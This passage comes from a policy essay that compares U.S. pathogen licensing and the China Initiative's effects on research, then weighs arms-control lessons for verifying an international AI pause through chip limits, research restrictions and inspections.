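These numbers mean little without a comparison group. Suppose papers on a regulated germ fall from 100 to 90 a year, while papers on a similar unregulated germ rise from 100 to 105. Without the rule, the regulated field would probably have gained five papers instead of losing ten, so the better estimate of the rule's effect is a loss of fifteen. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The estimate is misleading if something else affects only the regulated field at the same time, which may well have happened in both American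 cases.

### Licences for dangerous germs

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. No law barred him from having them, according to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015). Harris had sent the supplier a false letterhead to make his home look like a laboratory, and he later pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering officials to list the most dangerous germs and toxins, which became known as select agents. From 1997 laboratories that shipped or received them had to register.

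In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, and 22 people fell ill and five of them died. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the strain in the letters. The list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had kept its anthrax in the freezer since before 1997 had never had to register.

Two laws, the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 and a bioterrorism act of June 2002, extended the rules from shipping to possession. A laboratory must now register before it holds or uses a select agent, and federal inspectors may check it. Everyone with access must give fingerprints and undergo a government background check. The law excludes several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs, and nationals of countries the United States lists as supporting terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Possessing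 a type or quantity of germ that has no peaceful justification can bring ten years in prison. By the end of 2012, officials had registered over 400 facilities and approved more than 13,171 people.

The rules are strict but fairly easy to understand. A biologist can look up whether her organism is on the list, and once officials approve her and her laboratory, she may work on it. At first the same controls applied to every listed organism, however hard it was to use as a weapon. After scientists complained, officials chose 13 of the most dangerous for extra security and left the rest under the ordinary rules.

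Approved staff could still misuse the biological agents they worked with. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist with authorised access to the bacteria. He died before prosecutors could charge him. Laboratories must now keep assessing staff approved to work with the 13 most dangerous agents.

### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

In January 2003, Thomas Butler, who headed the infectious diseases division at Texas Tech University, told his safety officer that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Tanne (2004), in *Infectious diseases expert sentenced to prison and fined*, reports that a terrorism alert followed. FBI agents questioned Butler, who signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials. He later withdrew the statement.

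Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. According to a news report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, these included lying to investigators, moving plague bacteria without permits, tax fraud and diverting payments for clinical trials from his university to himself. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of the central lying charge and most of the plague charges. It convicted him on 44 financial counts and on three export counts over a mislabelled parcel of bacteria. The judge could have given him nine years but sentenced him to two. He also had to pay a $15,000 fine and $38,675 to the university.

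Miller's *Thomas Butler loses appeal* reports that an appeal court unanimously upheld Butler's conviction. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2006. By then, Butler had served 19 months and was looking for a scientific job.

His colleagues saw the case as a warning. Murray, Anderson and colleagues stress in *Destroying the life and career of a valued physician scientist* that the investigation began after he voluntarily reported the missing vials. The jury clearly thought he had cheated his university, so the government jailed him for more than careless paperwork. But another biologist with a missing sample could reasonably conclude that reporting it would lead the FBI to investigate her finances as well as her lab.

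Tomas Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut, got into trouble in 2002 for keeping animal tissue infected with anthrax. Staff had told him to clear out a freezer, and he took this to mean that he could save what was useful. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reports that prosecutors charged him with "unjustified possession of a select agent". His supervisors told investigators that keeping such specimens was ordinary practice. Foral avoided a trial by doing community service.

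Laboratories kept reporting losses despite these cases, though the cases may have discouraged some reports. Morse cites a review of 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010, 88 of them about losses and 639 about releases. Investigators confirmed only one loss, a sample that a shipping company had probably destroyed, and found no thefts. But the law required laboratories to report incidents, and nobody knows how many they didn't report.

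### What happened to anthrax and Ebola research

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez et al., 2010) tested whether the new laws harmed research by studying papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after they passed. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not a select agent, as a comparison, and excluded review articles and other papers that the rules would not affect.

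Research on both regulated germs grew after 2002. Scientists published more papers a year, and more new authors entered the field. The work also spread to more institutions, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to shrink to a few well-equipped centres. Newcomers outnumbered any scientists who left for fear of prosecution.

The cost per paper, however, rose. Dias and colleagues divided the number of papers on each organism by the federal funding for it. Morse reports their results, from which the size of the increase can be calculated.

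| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Later cost of a paper as a multiple of the earlier cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Dias and colleagues describe this as roughly a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But *Klebsiella* papers also became about 50 per cent more expensive, even though no new security rules applied to them. Divided by that increase, the rise is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The Ebola rise is small enough that ordinary differences between the fields might explain it.

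Even the adjusted anthrax figure probably exaggerates the effect of the rules. After the letters, the NIH increased its annual biodefence spending from around $50 million to about $1.5 billion in two years. Grants count as soon as an agency awards them, whereas papers may take several years, so a sudden increase in funding makes a field look inefficient even if nothing else changes. Much of the new money also paid for different work. A laboratory can write several papers about anthrax genes for the price of one vaccine trial in monkeys. Morse adds that universities were moving more of their scientists' salaries onto grants. He helped design the first select agent rule, so he has some interest in defending the system, but these objections are sound.

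The rules clearly did make some research slower and more expensive. Elizabeth Casman, one of the paper's authors, told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that researchers were spending grant money on cameras, guards and walls. Some said the paperwork doubled the time their work took, because they had to record exact volumes even when moving a few drops between containers. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said that in 1998 a new colleague could get into the highest-security laboratory in about a month, but by 2010 it took six to nine months to get into even the level below. She had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier who had died of the infection. In an earlier survey of select agent researchers, about 40 per cent said they had used research funds for security upgrades.

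#### Collaboration and departures

Joint papers by American and foreign authors increased for Ebola but fell in the part of anthrax research that did not require live, dangerous bacteria. Restrictions on shipping and handling the bacteria can't easily explain that fall. Scientists may have avoided the subject because of its association with terrorism, which would be a chilling effect in the strict sense, or new American money may have drawn them towards partners at home.

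Dias and colleagues also found that authors left select agent research faster than *Klebsiella* research. More than one well-known scientist publicly gave up select agents rather than comply with the law. But many who left had only recently entered the field, and Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. Because a boom attracts people who don't stay, the turnover is weak evidence that fear drove researchers out.

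In another survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that officials should regulate these agents, and they considered the background check the most effective part of the system. Many still worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. The survey left out everyone who had already quit, whose views were probably less favourable.

### The aims and cases of the China Initiative

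The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, according to Skadden's *DOJ steps back from China Initiative* (2022). It was responding to a serious problem. According to department figures quoted in WorldECR (2022), about 80 per cent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60 per cent of its trade secret cases had some connection to China. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said the threats extended to universities and research institutions.

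The China Initiative's clearest successes came outside universities. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal jet-engine secrets from American companies. The academic cases mostly involved scientists who had not told American funders about their links to Chinese institutions. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that officials openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen. *MIT Technology Review* examined the whole programme in December 2021 and found that only about a quarter of the cases alleged economic espionage and that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese descent.

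Some scientists had lied. Song Guo Zheng, a professor at Ohio State University, admitted hiding Chinese support while using American grants, and received 37 months in prison. A jury found that the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber had lied about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme and had not declared his income from it. A judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail and six months of home confinement.

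Other prosecutions failed. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a job in Beijing from NASA. The first jury could not agree on a verdict, and an FBI agent admitted in court that he had used false information to put Hu on the no-fly list. A judge acquitted Hu in September 2021 because, according to *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026), prosecutors could not show that he had misled NASA. The university had already dismissed Hu but later rehired him.

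Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, on 14 January 2021 for allegedly hiding Chinese connections in a grant application to the Energy Department. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. A year later prosecutors dropped every charge, admitting they could no longer prove the case, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. Energy Department officials had told them that the form did not require Chen to list those connections.

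On the day of Chen's arrest, the White House ordered federal agencies to standardise their disclosure rules. Until then each agency had its own forms and definitions, so a scientist could honestly misjudge what to report.

### The NIH investigations

The NIH ran a separate campaign that reached many more scientists. On 20 August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding, and the agency began asking them about individual researchers. Jia, Roberts and colleagues report in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024) that by July 2021 the investigations had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90 per cent of the cases concerned China. The NIH did not publish a notice explaining its disclosure rules until July 2019, almost a year after the letter, but it maintained that the rules were not new.

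The NIH could put a scientist's job at risk without proving a crime, because universities that depended on its grants had good reason to act on a letter from the agency. The journal *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of 246 scientists under suspicion had lost their jobs. As in the Oppenheimer hearing, officials could end a career by controlling access to something the scientist needed.

### What Chinese-American scientists feared

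Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They released their results as a preprint, then published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023.

- 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China.
- 42 per cent feared doing research at all.
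- 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States.
- 45 per cent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.

These figures are probably too high for Chinese-American scientists as a whole. No list of them exists to sample at random, so Xie and colleagues relied on people who chose to answer. The researchers worked on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group formed in response to Chen's arrest. They acknowledge that both the selection of respondents and the wish to give a sympathetic answer would exaggerate the harm. The survey also took place around the time prosecutors dropped Chen's case and the department ended the programme, so the subject was constantly in the news. Two similar surveys gave consistent results but could share these biases.

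Of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66 per cent feared that their work with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want to avoid grants, but the difference disappeared once Xie and colleagues controlled for fear. Some of the fear had other sources. When respondents explained why they felt unsafe, 65 per cent mentioned anti-Asian hate and violence, almost as many as the 67 per cent who mentioned government investigations.

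Thinking about leaving is also much easier than leaving. Xie and colleagues used the addresses on over 2.3 million papers to estimate how many Chinese-origin scientists had moved back to China. Samson gives the annual figures as 900 in 2010 and over 2,600 in 2021. Much of that increase came before 2018, while China was already offering money and good positions to scientists abroad. After 2018, departures rose faster in most groups but slowed among junior life scientists, even though the NIH investigations should have given them an extra reason to go.

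### What happened to their papers

Jia and colleagues give the best estimate of the effect on published research. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. They followed both groups from 2015 to 2021, treating 2019 as the first year the NIH campaign could have had an effect.

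Citations fell sharply in both groups, because recent papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale, they fell by 0.96 for the scientists with Chinese partners and by 0.87 for the others. The difference of 0.09 means the first group lost about 9 per cent more. After adjusting for earlier productivity, earlier NIH support and whether a scientist was Asian, Jia and colleagues put the extra loss at 10.5 per cent. The number of papers fell by only about 2 per cent in biomedical journals and about 1 per cent overall.

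Several details fit the idea that the investigations caused the loss. The two groups followed similar trends until 2018. Fields that depended more on NIH money or on Chinese partners had larger losses. Where the share of joint American and Chinese papers was 4 percentage points higher, the loss was about 6 points greater. Asian scientists lost more citations than others on NIH-funded papers. Scientists did not make up for their lost Chinese partnerships by working more with people elsewhere.

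The pandemic is the obvious alternative explanation, since China closed its borders more tightly and for longer than most countries. Jia and colleagues reply that the gap appeared in 2019, which is evidence against that explanation. But most papers published in 2019 came from research that began before Collins sent his letter, so his campaign had little time to make the work worse. Other scientists may have become less willing to cite it, or Chinese scientists may have cited it less as contacts declined. Jia and colleagues can't separate such a change from a decline in quality, so the 10.5 per cent should not be read as how much research America lost.

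Losses were no larger at universities where the press had reported an investigation than at others. This could mean that fear spread far beyond the people under suspicion, or that general hostility between the two governments caused the losses. Interviews with 12 scientists at least partly support the first explanation. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had almost had to close their laboratory. Others were not under investigation but avoided new projects with China because any error in reporting them might attract scrutiny. Some changed research topics because they felt they had to choose between American grants and Chinese colleagues.

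Chinese science seems to have suffered too. Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in *Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?* (2023), found that after the Initiative began, Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans published papers of lower average quality and turned to other partners. The effect was stronger among more productive researchers. An official trying to slow a rival might count that as a success, but the NIH investigations concerned medical research that could benefit patients in both countries.

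Joint American and Chinese papers in all fields fell sharply in 2021, according to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022). The study also points to political tension and lower demand for visas, and the fall came after a year of closed borders. The decline alone is therefore weak evidence of the Initiative's effect.

### Why the Justice Department ended the programme

On 23 February 2022, Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, announced the end of the China Initiative after a three-month review. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), he defended the prosecutors, saying he believed that genuine security concerns had driven their work and that the threat from China was still growing. But he thought that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to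 people with ties to China. According to NextShark's *Justice Department ends Trump administration’s ‘China Initiative’ amid anti-Asian claims*, he added that the resulting loss of trust could damage national security.

The department replaced the Initiative with a strategy that covered several hostile countries. Olsen's division would supervise academic cases more closely and decide whether to treat them as civil rather than criminal matters, according to Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump’s Troubled ‘China Initiative’ After Failures, Criticism* (2022).

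Critics thought the programme had failed to achieve its own aims. Thorp (2022) wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that it had produced very little evidence of scientists passing trade secrets to China. Thorp edits the *Science* journals and was speaking for the profession under investigation, but the list of academic cases supports him. The programme's defenders could answer that a scientist who hides a second employer is a security risk even if he has passed on no secrets, and that prosecutions may have deterred others.

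The NIH was slower to change course. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 NIH director Monica Bertagnolli acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers and promised to repair relations with them.

### The attempted revival

In September 2025, a House committee voted 34 to 28 for spending-bill language directing the Justice Department to restore the China Initiative's policies. Samson reports that lawmakers removed the language in January 2026 after 82 groups supported a letter of protest.

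Defence lawyers say the government has revived the China Initiative without using the name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who represented Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reports that Fisher had seen a large increase in investigations of researchers with links to China. Agents had searched some of his clients' homes and stopped other clients at the border, but most of the investigations had not led to charges. Another lawyer on the panel, Clay Zhu, said officials now preferred civil enforcement, which attracts less attention. Both lawyers see only the people who come to them for help, so they cannot measure the change they describe.

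At least one of the new cases is about handling biological material. After four months in detention, Youhuang Xiang, a research scholar at Indiana University, pleaded guilty in April 2026 in a case over smuggled *E. coli* samples, and the government deported him to China (NextShark, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). A biologist can avoid such a case by getting the right permit. It is less clear how a scientist can avoid an investigation that never leads to a charge, and these investigations can do terrible harm. Samson reports that Jane Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, took her own life in July 2024 after a long investigation of this kind.

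### Licences compared with suspicion

Under the select agent rules, a scientist who wants to study anthrax can find out what the law requires, apply for permission and rely on the answer. A Chinese-American engineer in 2019 had no such procedure. He could fill in every form carefully and still worry that an investigator would read it differently or suspect him because of his ancestry. If uncertainty frightens people, the China Initiative should have chilled more lawful research than the select agent rules did.

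The evidence suggests, though not very strongly, that policing scientists chills lawful research. Under pathogen licensing, the number of papers and authors grew, and scientists complained mainly about time and money. Under the China Initiative and the NIH investigations, scientists who had not been accused of anything avoided grants and partners, most often citing fear of making a mistake. Licensing seems to make each project slower and more expensive, while suspicion discourages scientists from starting certain projects at all.

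This comparison is difficult because the government spent heavily on biodefence while it was tightening the rules. The grants could have hidden much of the fear among scientists, and nobody paid scientists extra to keep working with China. The two groups also faced different risks outside the laboratory, since anthrax researchers did not have to deal with racial abuse. Licensing also left some uncertainty, both for Butler's colleagues and for the scientists who feared breaking the rules by accident. The results can't be compared directly either, because one is a rise in the cost of anthrax papers and the other is a fall in citations.

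None of these studies measures how much the policies benefited the public. Inspectors have recorded no thefts of select agents, but thefts may have been very rare before the rules too, and a trained microbiologist can still collect many of the listed germs from nature. Nobody outside the government can say how much espionage the China Initiative prevented. Counting papers can't settle whether a policy is worth having, because one that chills some lawful research might still be worth having if it stops an epidemic or the theft of a weapon design.

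A better test of licensing could use changes to the select agent list, which officials review every two years. Germs join or leave the list at different times. The coronavirus that causes SARS, for example, joined around the end of 2012, long after the surge in biodefence funding. A study could compare research on such germs before and after a change, with similar unlisted germs as a control. This would separate the effect of the rules from that of the funding much better than a study built around 2002.

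## What the earlier regimes have in common, and how far they resemble AI

The earlier attempts to police dangerous knowledge differ so much that almost anyone can find one to support their view of AI. Comparing them side by side makes it harder to pick only the convenient ones. In the table, "how long it held" means how long a rule stayed in force, whether or not people obeyed it. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has been in force for over fifty years, though the Soviet Union violated it from the start.

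| Regime | What it controlled | How violations came to light | Who punished violators | How long it held | Cost to lawful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Enriched uranium, plutonium and their plants | Inspectors in North Korea; mostly spies, defectors and exiles elsewhere | Security Council, allies or armies | Since 1970; one withdrawal | Records and visits; basic research exempt |
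| US-Soviet missile treaties | Missiles and launchers | Satellites, other intelligence and inspectors | Nobody; the other side could only leave | INF 1988–2019; START treaties 1994–2026, with a gap | Little outside weapons plants |
| Nuclear secrecy | Information | Counter-intelligence; open publication | American courts and clearance boards | Since 1946; first Soviet test in 1949 | Duplicated fusion research, lost careers |
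| Grants to Soviet weapons scientists | People | Audits of the funded work only | Donors could stop paying | Moscow centre, 1994–2015 | None, but some weapons institutes benefited |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germs and toxins, by purpose | Defectors | Nobody | Since 1975 | Almost none |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals, by purpose | Mostly the use of the weapons | Other members, weakly | Since 1997 | Occasional factory visits; small laboratories exempt |
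| American cryptography controls | Equipment, software, some papers | Open publication | Prosecutors, rarely | 1970s to 2000 | Weak encryption, lost sales |
| Recombinant DNA rules | Certain experiments | Gossip and journalists | Funders and universities | Pause of seven months; rules from 1976, soon loosened | Two or three years' delay at most |
| Pauses on altered viruses | Experiments and their funding | Researchers' own reports | Funders | One year from 2012; three from 2014; again since 2025 | Halted projects, some of them useful |
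| China's ban on implanting edited embryos | A medical procedure | A journalist | A Chinese court | Since 2003 | Hard to measure |
| CoCom | Machines, computers, designs | A former employee | Mainly the United States | 1949–1994 | Lost sales, slow licences |
| American pathogen licences | Listed germs and people with access | Laboratories' own reports | Courts and regulators | Since 1997, stricter from 2002 | Slower and more expensive research |
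| China Initiative | Undisclosed foreign ties; spying | FBI and funders' inquiries | Prosecutors and universities | 2018–2022 | Lost partners, grants and jobs |

Insiders and journalists exposed more of the serious violations than inspectors did. Inspectors doing routine work were the first to discover only one of the secret nuclear programmes, North Korea's. This comparison probably understates the value of inspectors, because a government that expects them at a declared plant may decide not to cheat there.

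Violators usually faced serious consequences only when they depended on somebody who objected. Martin Cline needed federal grants, Toshiba needed American customers, and Taiwan needed American protection. Nobody had similar leverage over the Soviet Union when it built Biopreparat. Even dependence did not always stop violators, since North Korea badly needed foreign fuel and built a bomb anyway.

The international regimes that lasted longest left most research alone. Where officials did restrict research, the restrictions were brief, narrow, or limited to people within one government's reach. The longest completed pause lasted about three years. That doesn't prove longer restrictions must fail. Biologists dropped the DNA rules because the danger turned out to be small, and nobody has tested how they would have behaved if it had been large.

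### Why some regimes worked better than others

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, give the broadest explanation of why arms control succeeds or fails. They argue that governments have to want restraint, which depends on how useful they find a weapon and how horrible or disruptive they think it is. Restraint also has to be feasible, which requires a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, and some way to verify compliance and punish violations. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree.

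This fits gas and germs, which most armies had come to regard as poor weapons. It fits nuclear weapons less well, because nearly every country has renounced them even though they are extremely useful. Scharre and Lamberth could answer that an American or Soviet guarantee made a bomb less useful to many of those countries. That is plausible, but it shows how easily one can adjust an estimate of a weapon's usefulness after seeing what a government did. In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union drew opposite conclusions about how useful germ weapons were.

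Wasil and colleagues put more weight on verification and enforcement, along with incentives to join and procedures for keeping up with new technology. The contrast between the chemical and biological treaties supports their view. The 2015 deal with Iran does not, since it collapsed even though inspectors could see that Iran was complying. The 1974 pause on DNA experiments also fits their view poorly, because it had no inspectors and no known violations.

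Baker makes a narrower claim that fits the cases in the table better. He argues that inspectors have usually managed to verify nuclear agreements when they had adequate access, and that verifying AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips could be about as manageable. Governments would first need a way to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly. But the missile treaties didn't last despite good verification. Russia and the United States abandoned them over a violation that American intelligence had detected and over a war in Ukraine.

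The record mostly supports the claim in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, says instead that nuclear restraint came about largely because engineers built the tools to verify it. Satellites did make it possible to limit American and Soviet missile launchers in 1972. But the treaty banning all underground tests is still not in force, even though instruments for detecting them have improved enormously since 1963.

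Vermeer's study for RAND, a research organisation that often works for the American government, compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He emphasises whether people agree on norms and whether the thing being controlled is a physical asset or something people can copy. The second factor explains why uranium was easier to control than encryption software. Germs don't fit this distinction neatly, because they are physical but a government can regrow them from one vial. Agreement on norms did not stop He Jiankui, who broke a norm that nearly all his colleagues shared.

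The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer an explanation that fits more of these cases. As Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) summarise it in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, restraint becomes harder when outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is part of much of the economy. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, whereas a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or weapons. Chemicals are the main exception, because industry uses them everywhere and inspectors have still verified a great deal, probably in part because companies helped design the inspections.

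By most of these accounts, AI looks hard to restrict. It is used throughout the economy, the same model can serve an army or a hospital, and the two leading governments badly want it. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". However, the chips AI depends on make restriction more feasible.

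### Chips and fissile material

AI chips resemble fissile material in several ways that matter to inspectors. Few companies can make the best ones, each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a leading model needs thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their limit of 16 chips is therefore far below the smallest hidden cluster they are confident could be found. To find smaller clusters, they would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers.

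Chips are less like fissile material once someone has used them to train a model. Stolen plutonium shows up as a shortfall in the accounts, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more computation than their main limit allows, and they accept that nobody can stop people using the ones already free to download. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

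A nuclear weapon also needs a minimum amount of fissile material, whereas no one knows of a similar minimum for the computation that a capable AI system needs. The first plutonium bomb, in 1945, used about 6 kg, and the IAEA still bases its inspections on 8 kg. Skilled designers can use less, but the physics of a chain reaction sets a lower limit.

### What happens to a limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. To keep the same level out of reach, the limit on unmonitored chips has to fall at the same rate:

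limit after t years = 16 ÷ 3ᵗ

The 16-chip limit would fall to about 5.3 chips after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. A good home computer can match 0.6 of an H100, so inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's machines, which Scher and colleagues reject. The remaining option is to slow progress in algorithms, which is why the draft restricts research. One big discovery could also lower the limit sharply at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, and a gain of that size would cut a 16-chip limit to about two.

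The same arithmetic applies to the draft's limits on training. If training efficiency tripled every year, an unmonitored run of 10²² operations would match one of today's 10²⁴ runs in just over four years. People could then legally and privately build what the draft now forbids.

Recent estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues (2025) re-examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale experiments and survey of other work could account for less than a hundredfold improvement, or less than about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the rest came from gains that grow with the size of the training run, above all the switch to transformers. They concluded that progress had been much slower for small models.

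Aaron Scher, one of the draft's authors, argued the opposite in a December 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He estimated how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls, and presented the result as a quick analysis that might contain serious mistakes.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Chip limit after one year | Chip limit after three years | Time until a 10²² run matches today's 10²⁴ run |
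|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10.7 | 4.7 | 11 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 0.6 | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | Under 0.0001 | Just over a year |

At the lowest rate of algorithmic progress, governments could run a pause of several years with chip controls alone, without restricting research. At the highest, the chip limit would be nearly useless within a year, and even a fairly successful research ban might not keep it effective. If the ban meant that a year brought only as much progress as six months do now, the computation needed would still fall almost eightfold a year. The case for restricting research is therefore strongest in the middle of the range, where algorithms improve too fast to ignore but slowly enough for a ban to help.

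There is also good reason to doubt that any of these rates would continue. Researchers usually have to test an idea on large models to learn whether it works at scale, and the draft would stop them from training any. Some of the recent gains in small models probably came from training them on the output of bigger ones, and those gains would also slow if nobody built bigger ones. The limits on hardware might therefore produce some of the slowdown that Scher and colleagues want from the research ban. They could reply that they can't rely on this alone, because a researcher with a new idea might need very little hardware to show that it works.

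### Finding a few violators among many researchers

Restricting research means watching people, and the groups that might be watched differ greatly in size. Scher and colleagues' commentary puts the number of key researchers in the hundreds and the staff of the leading companies at about 5,000, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The smallest group is comparable in size to the group of nuclear specialists that Iran's enemies tracked. The largest is comparable to the upper estimate for senior Soviet weapons scientists, and donors never had a reliable list of those scientists.

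An invented example shows why the size of the group matters. Suppose officials use computer records and interviews to screen all 70,000 conference attendees for banned research, and ten of them are violators. The screen catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of innocent people. That would be impressive accuracy for judging what someone is working on, but the screen would still flag about 700 innocent people along with the nine violators.

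- Innocent people flagged: 69,990 × 0.01, or about 700
- Violators flagged: 9
- Chance that a flagged person is a violator: 9 ÷ 709, or about 1.3 per cent

Officials would then have to investigate about 79 people for each violator they found. Treating every flag as grounds for suspicion would put far more innocent scientists under investigation than the China Initiative and the NIH campaign did together. A second, independent test with the same error rate would leave about seven innocent people still flagged. But the two tests would probably make the same mistakes, since a researcher whose lawful work resembles banned work will look suspicious both times.

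Screening only the 5,000 company employees would flag about 50 innocent people, and screening 500 key researchers would flag about five. But a government running a secret project could recruit people on neither list, such as recent graduates.

Tips from insiders work much better than general screening. If whistleblowers name 100 people, including all ten violators, the same screen applied to those 100 would wrongly flag about one person. The history supports relying on tips, since many of the violations in the table came to light through someone who knew about them. Whistleblower protection probably has the best record of the MIRI draft's methods for checking on researchers.

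#### When the researcher is a machine

These headcounts rest on the assumption that people do the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic chose the definition, used its own models to rate the work, and counted work that people still supervised. The figures cover one company and do not show that a model can make an important discovery alone. But if the trend is roughly right, the number of qualified people will become a worse measure of how much research a country can do.

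Unlike a uranium enrichment plant, an AI model can suggest improvements to its own technology, a problem none of the earlier regimes faced. Inspectors cannot recruit a model as an informant by offering it asylum, and its owner can run a thousand unregistered copies. But those copies need chips, and their work can leave logs, so inspectors with access to a data centre might learn more there than from interviewing a reluctant physicist.

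### What arms-control specialists argued in 2026

Some specialists have tried to learn from past treaties by counting their provisions. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden gathered about 60 people for two days to work with its data on arms control. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report findings on 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties made between 1959 and 2015.

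In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Agreements among many countries used inspectors from an international organisation in 47.4 per cent of cases. Such organisations used cameras and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. All ten promises not to interfere with another country's satellites and similar methods were in treaties between two countries.

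Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send people to investigate anomalies. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The automatic trigger is a sensible answer to the failure of the chemical treaty's challenge inspections, which no government has been willing to request.

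The main weakness of this evidence is that it includes only agreements that governments accepted. The verification protocol for biological weapons, which the United States rejected in 2001, would be equally informative about what governments will tolerate. A government that resists ordinary challenge inspections may also resist automatic ones, because it could not bargain over them. MIRI's draft also begins as an agreement between two rivals, the United States and China, and for such agreements the same data suggest mutual inspection.

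Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with AI is imperfect. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while they think a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 largely still work, whereas AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. They say AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, rather than whether a substance is present. This contrast is slightly overstated, because the chemical treaty bans chlorine as a weapon but allows it in waterworks.

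A second analysis from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that treaties only partly match the level of oversight to the risk a weapon poses. It suggests regulating AI according to capability, with many compliance mechanisms rather than very intrusive ones. Governments may not accept more than that, but for anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger, it would mean inspecting the most dangerous technology only lightly.

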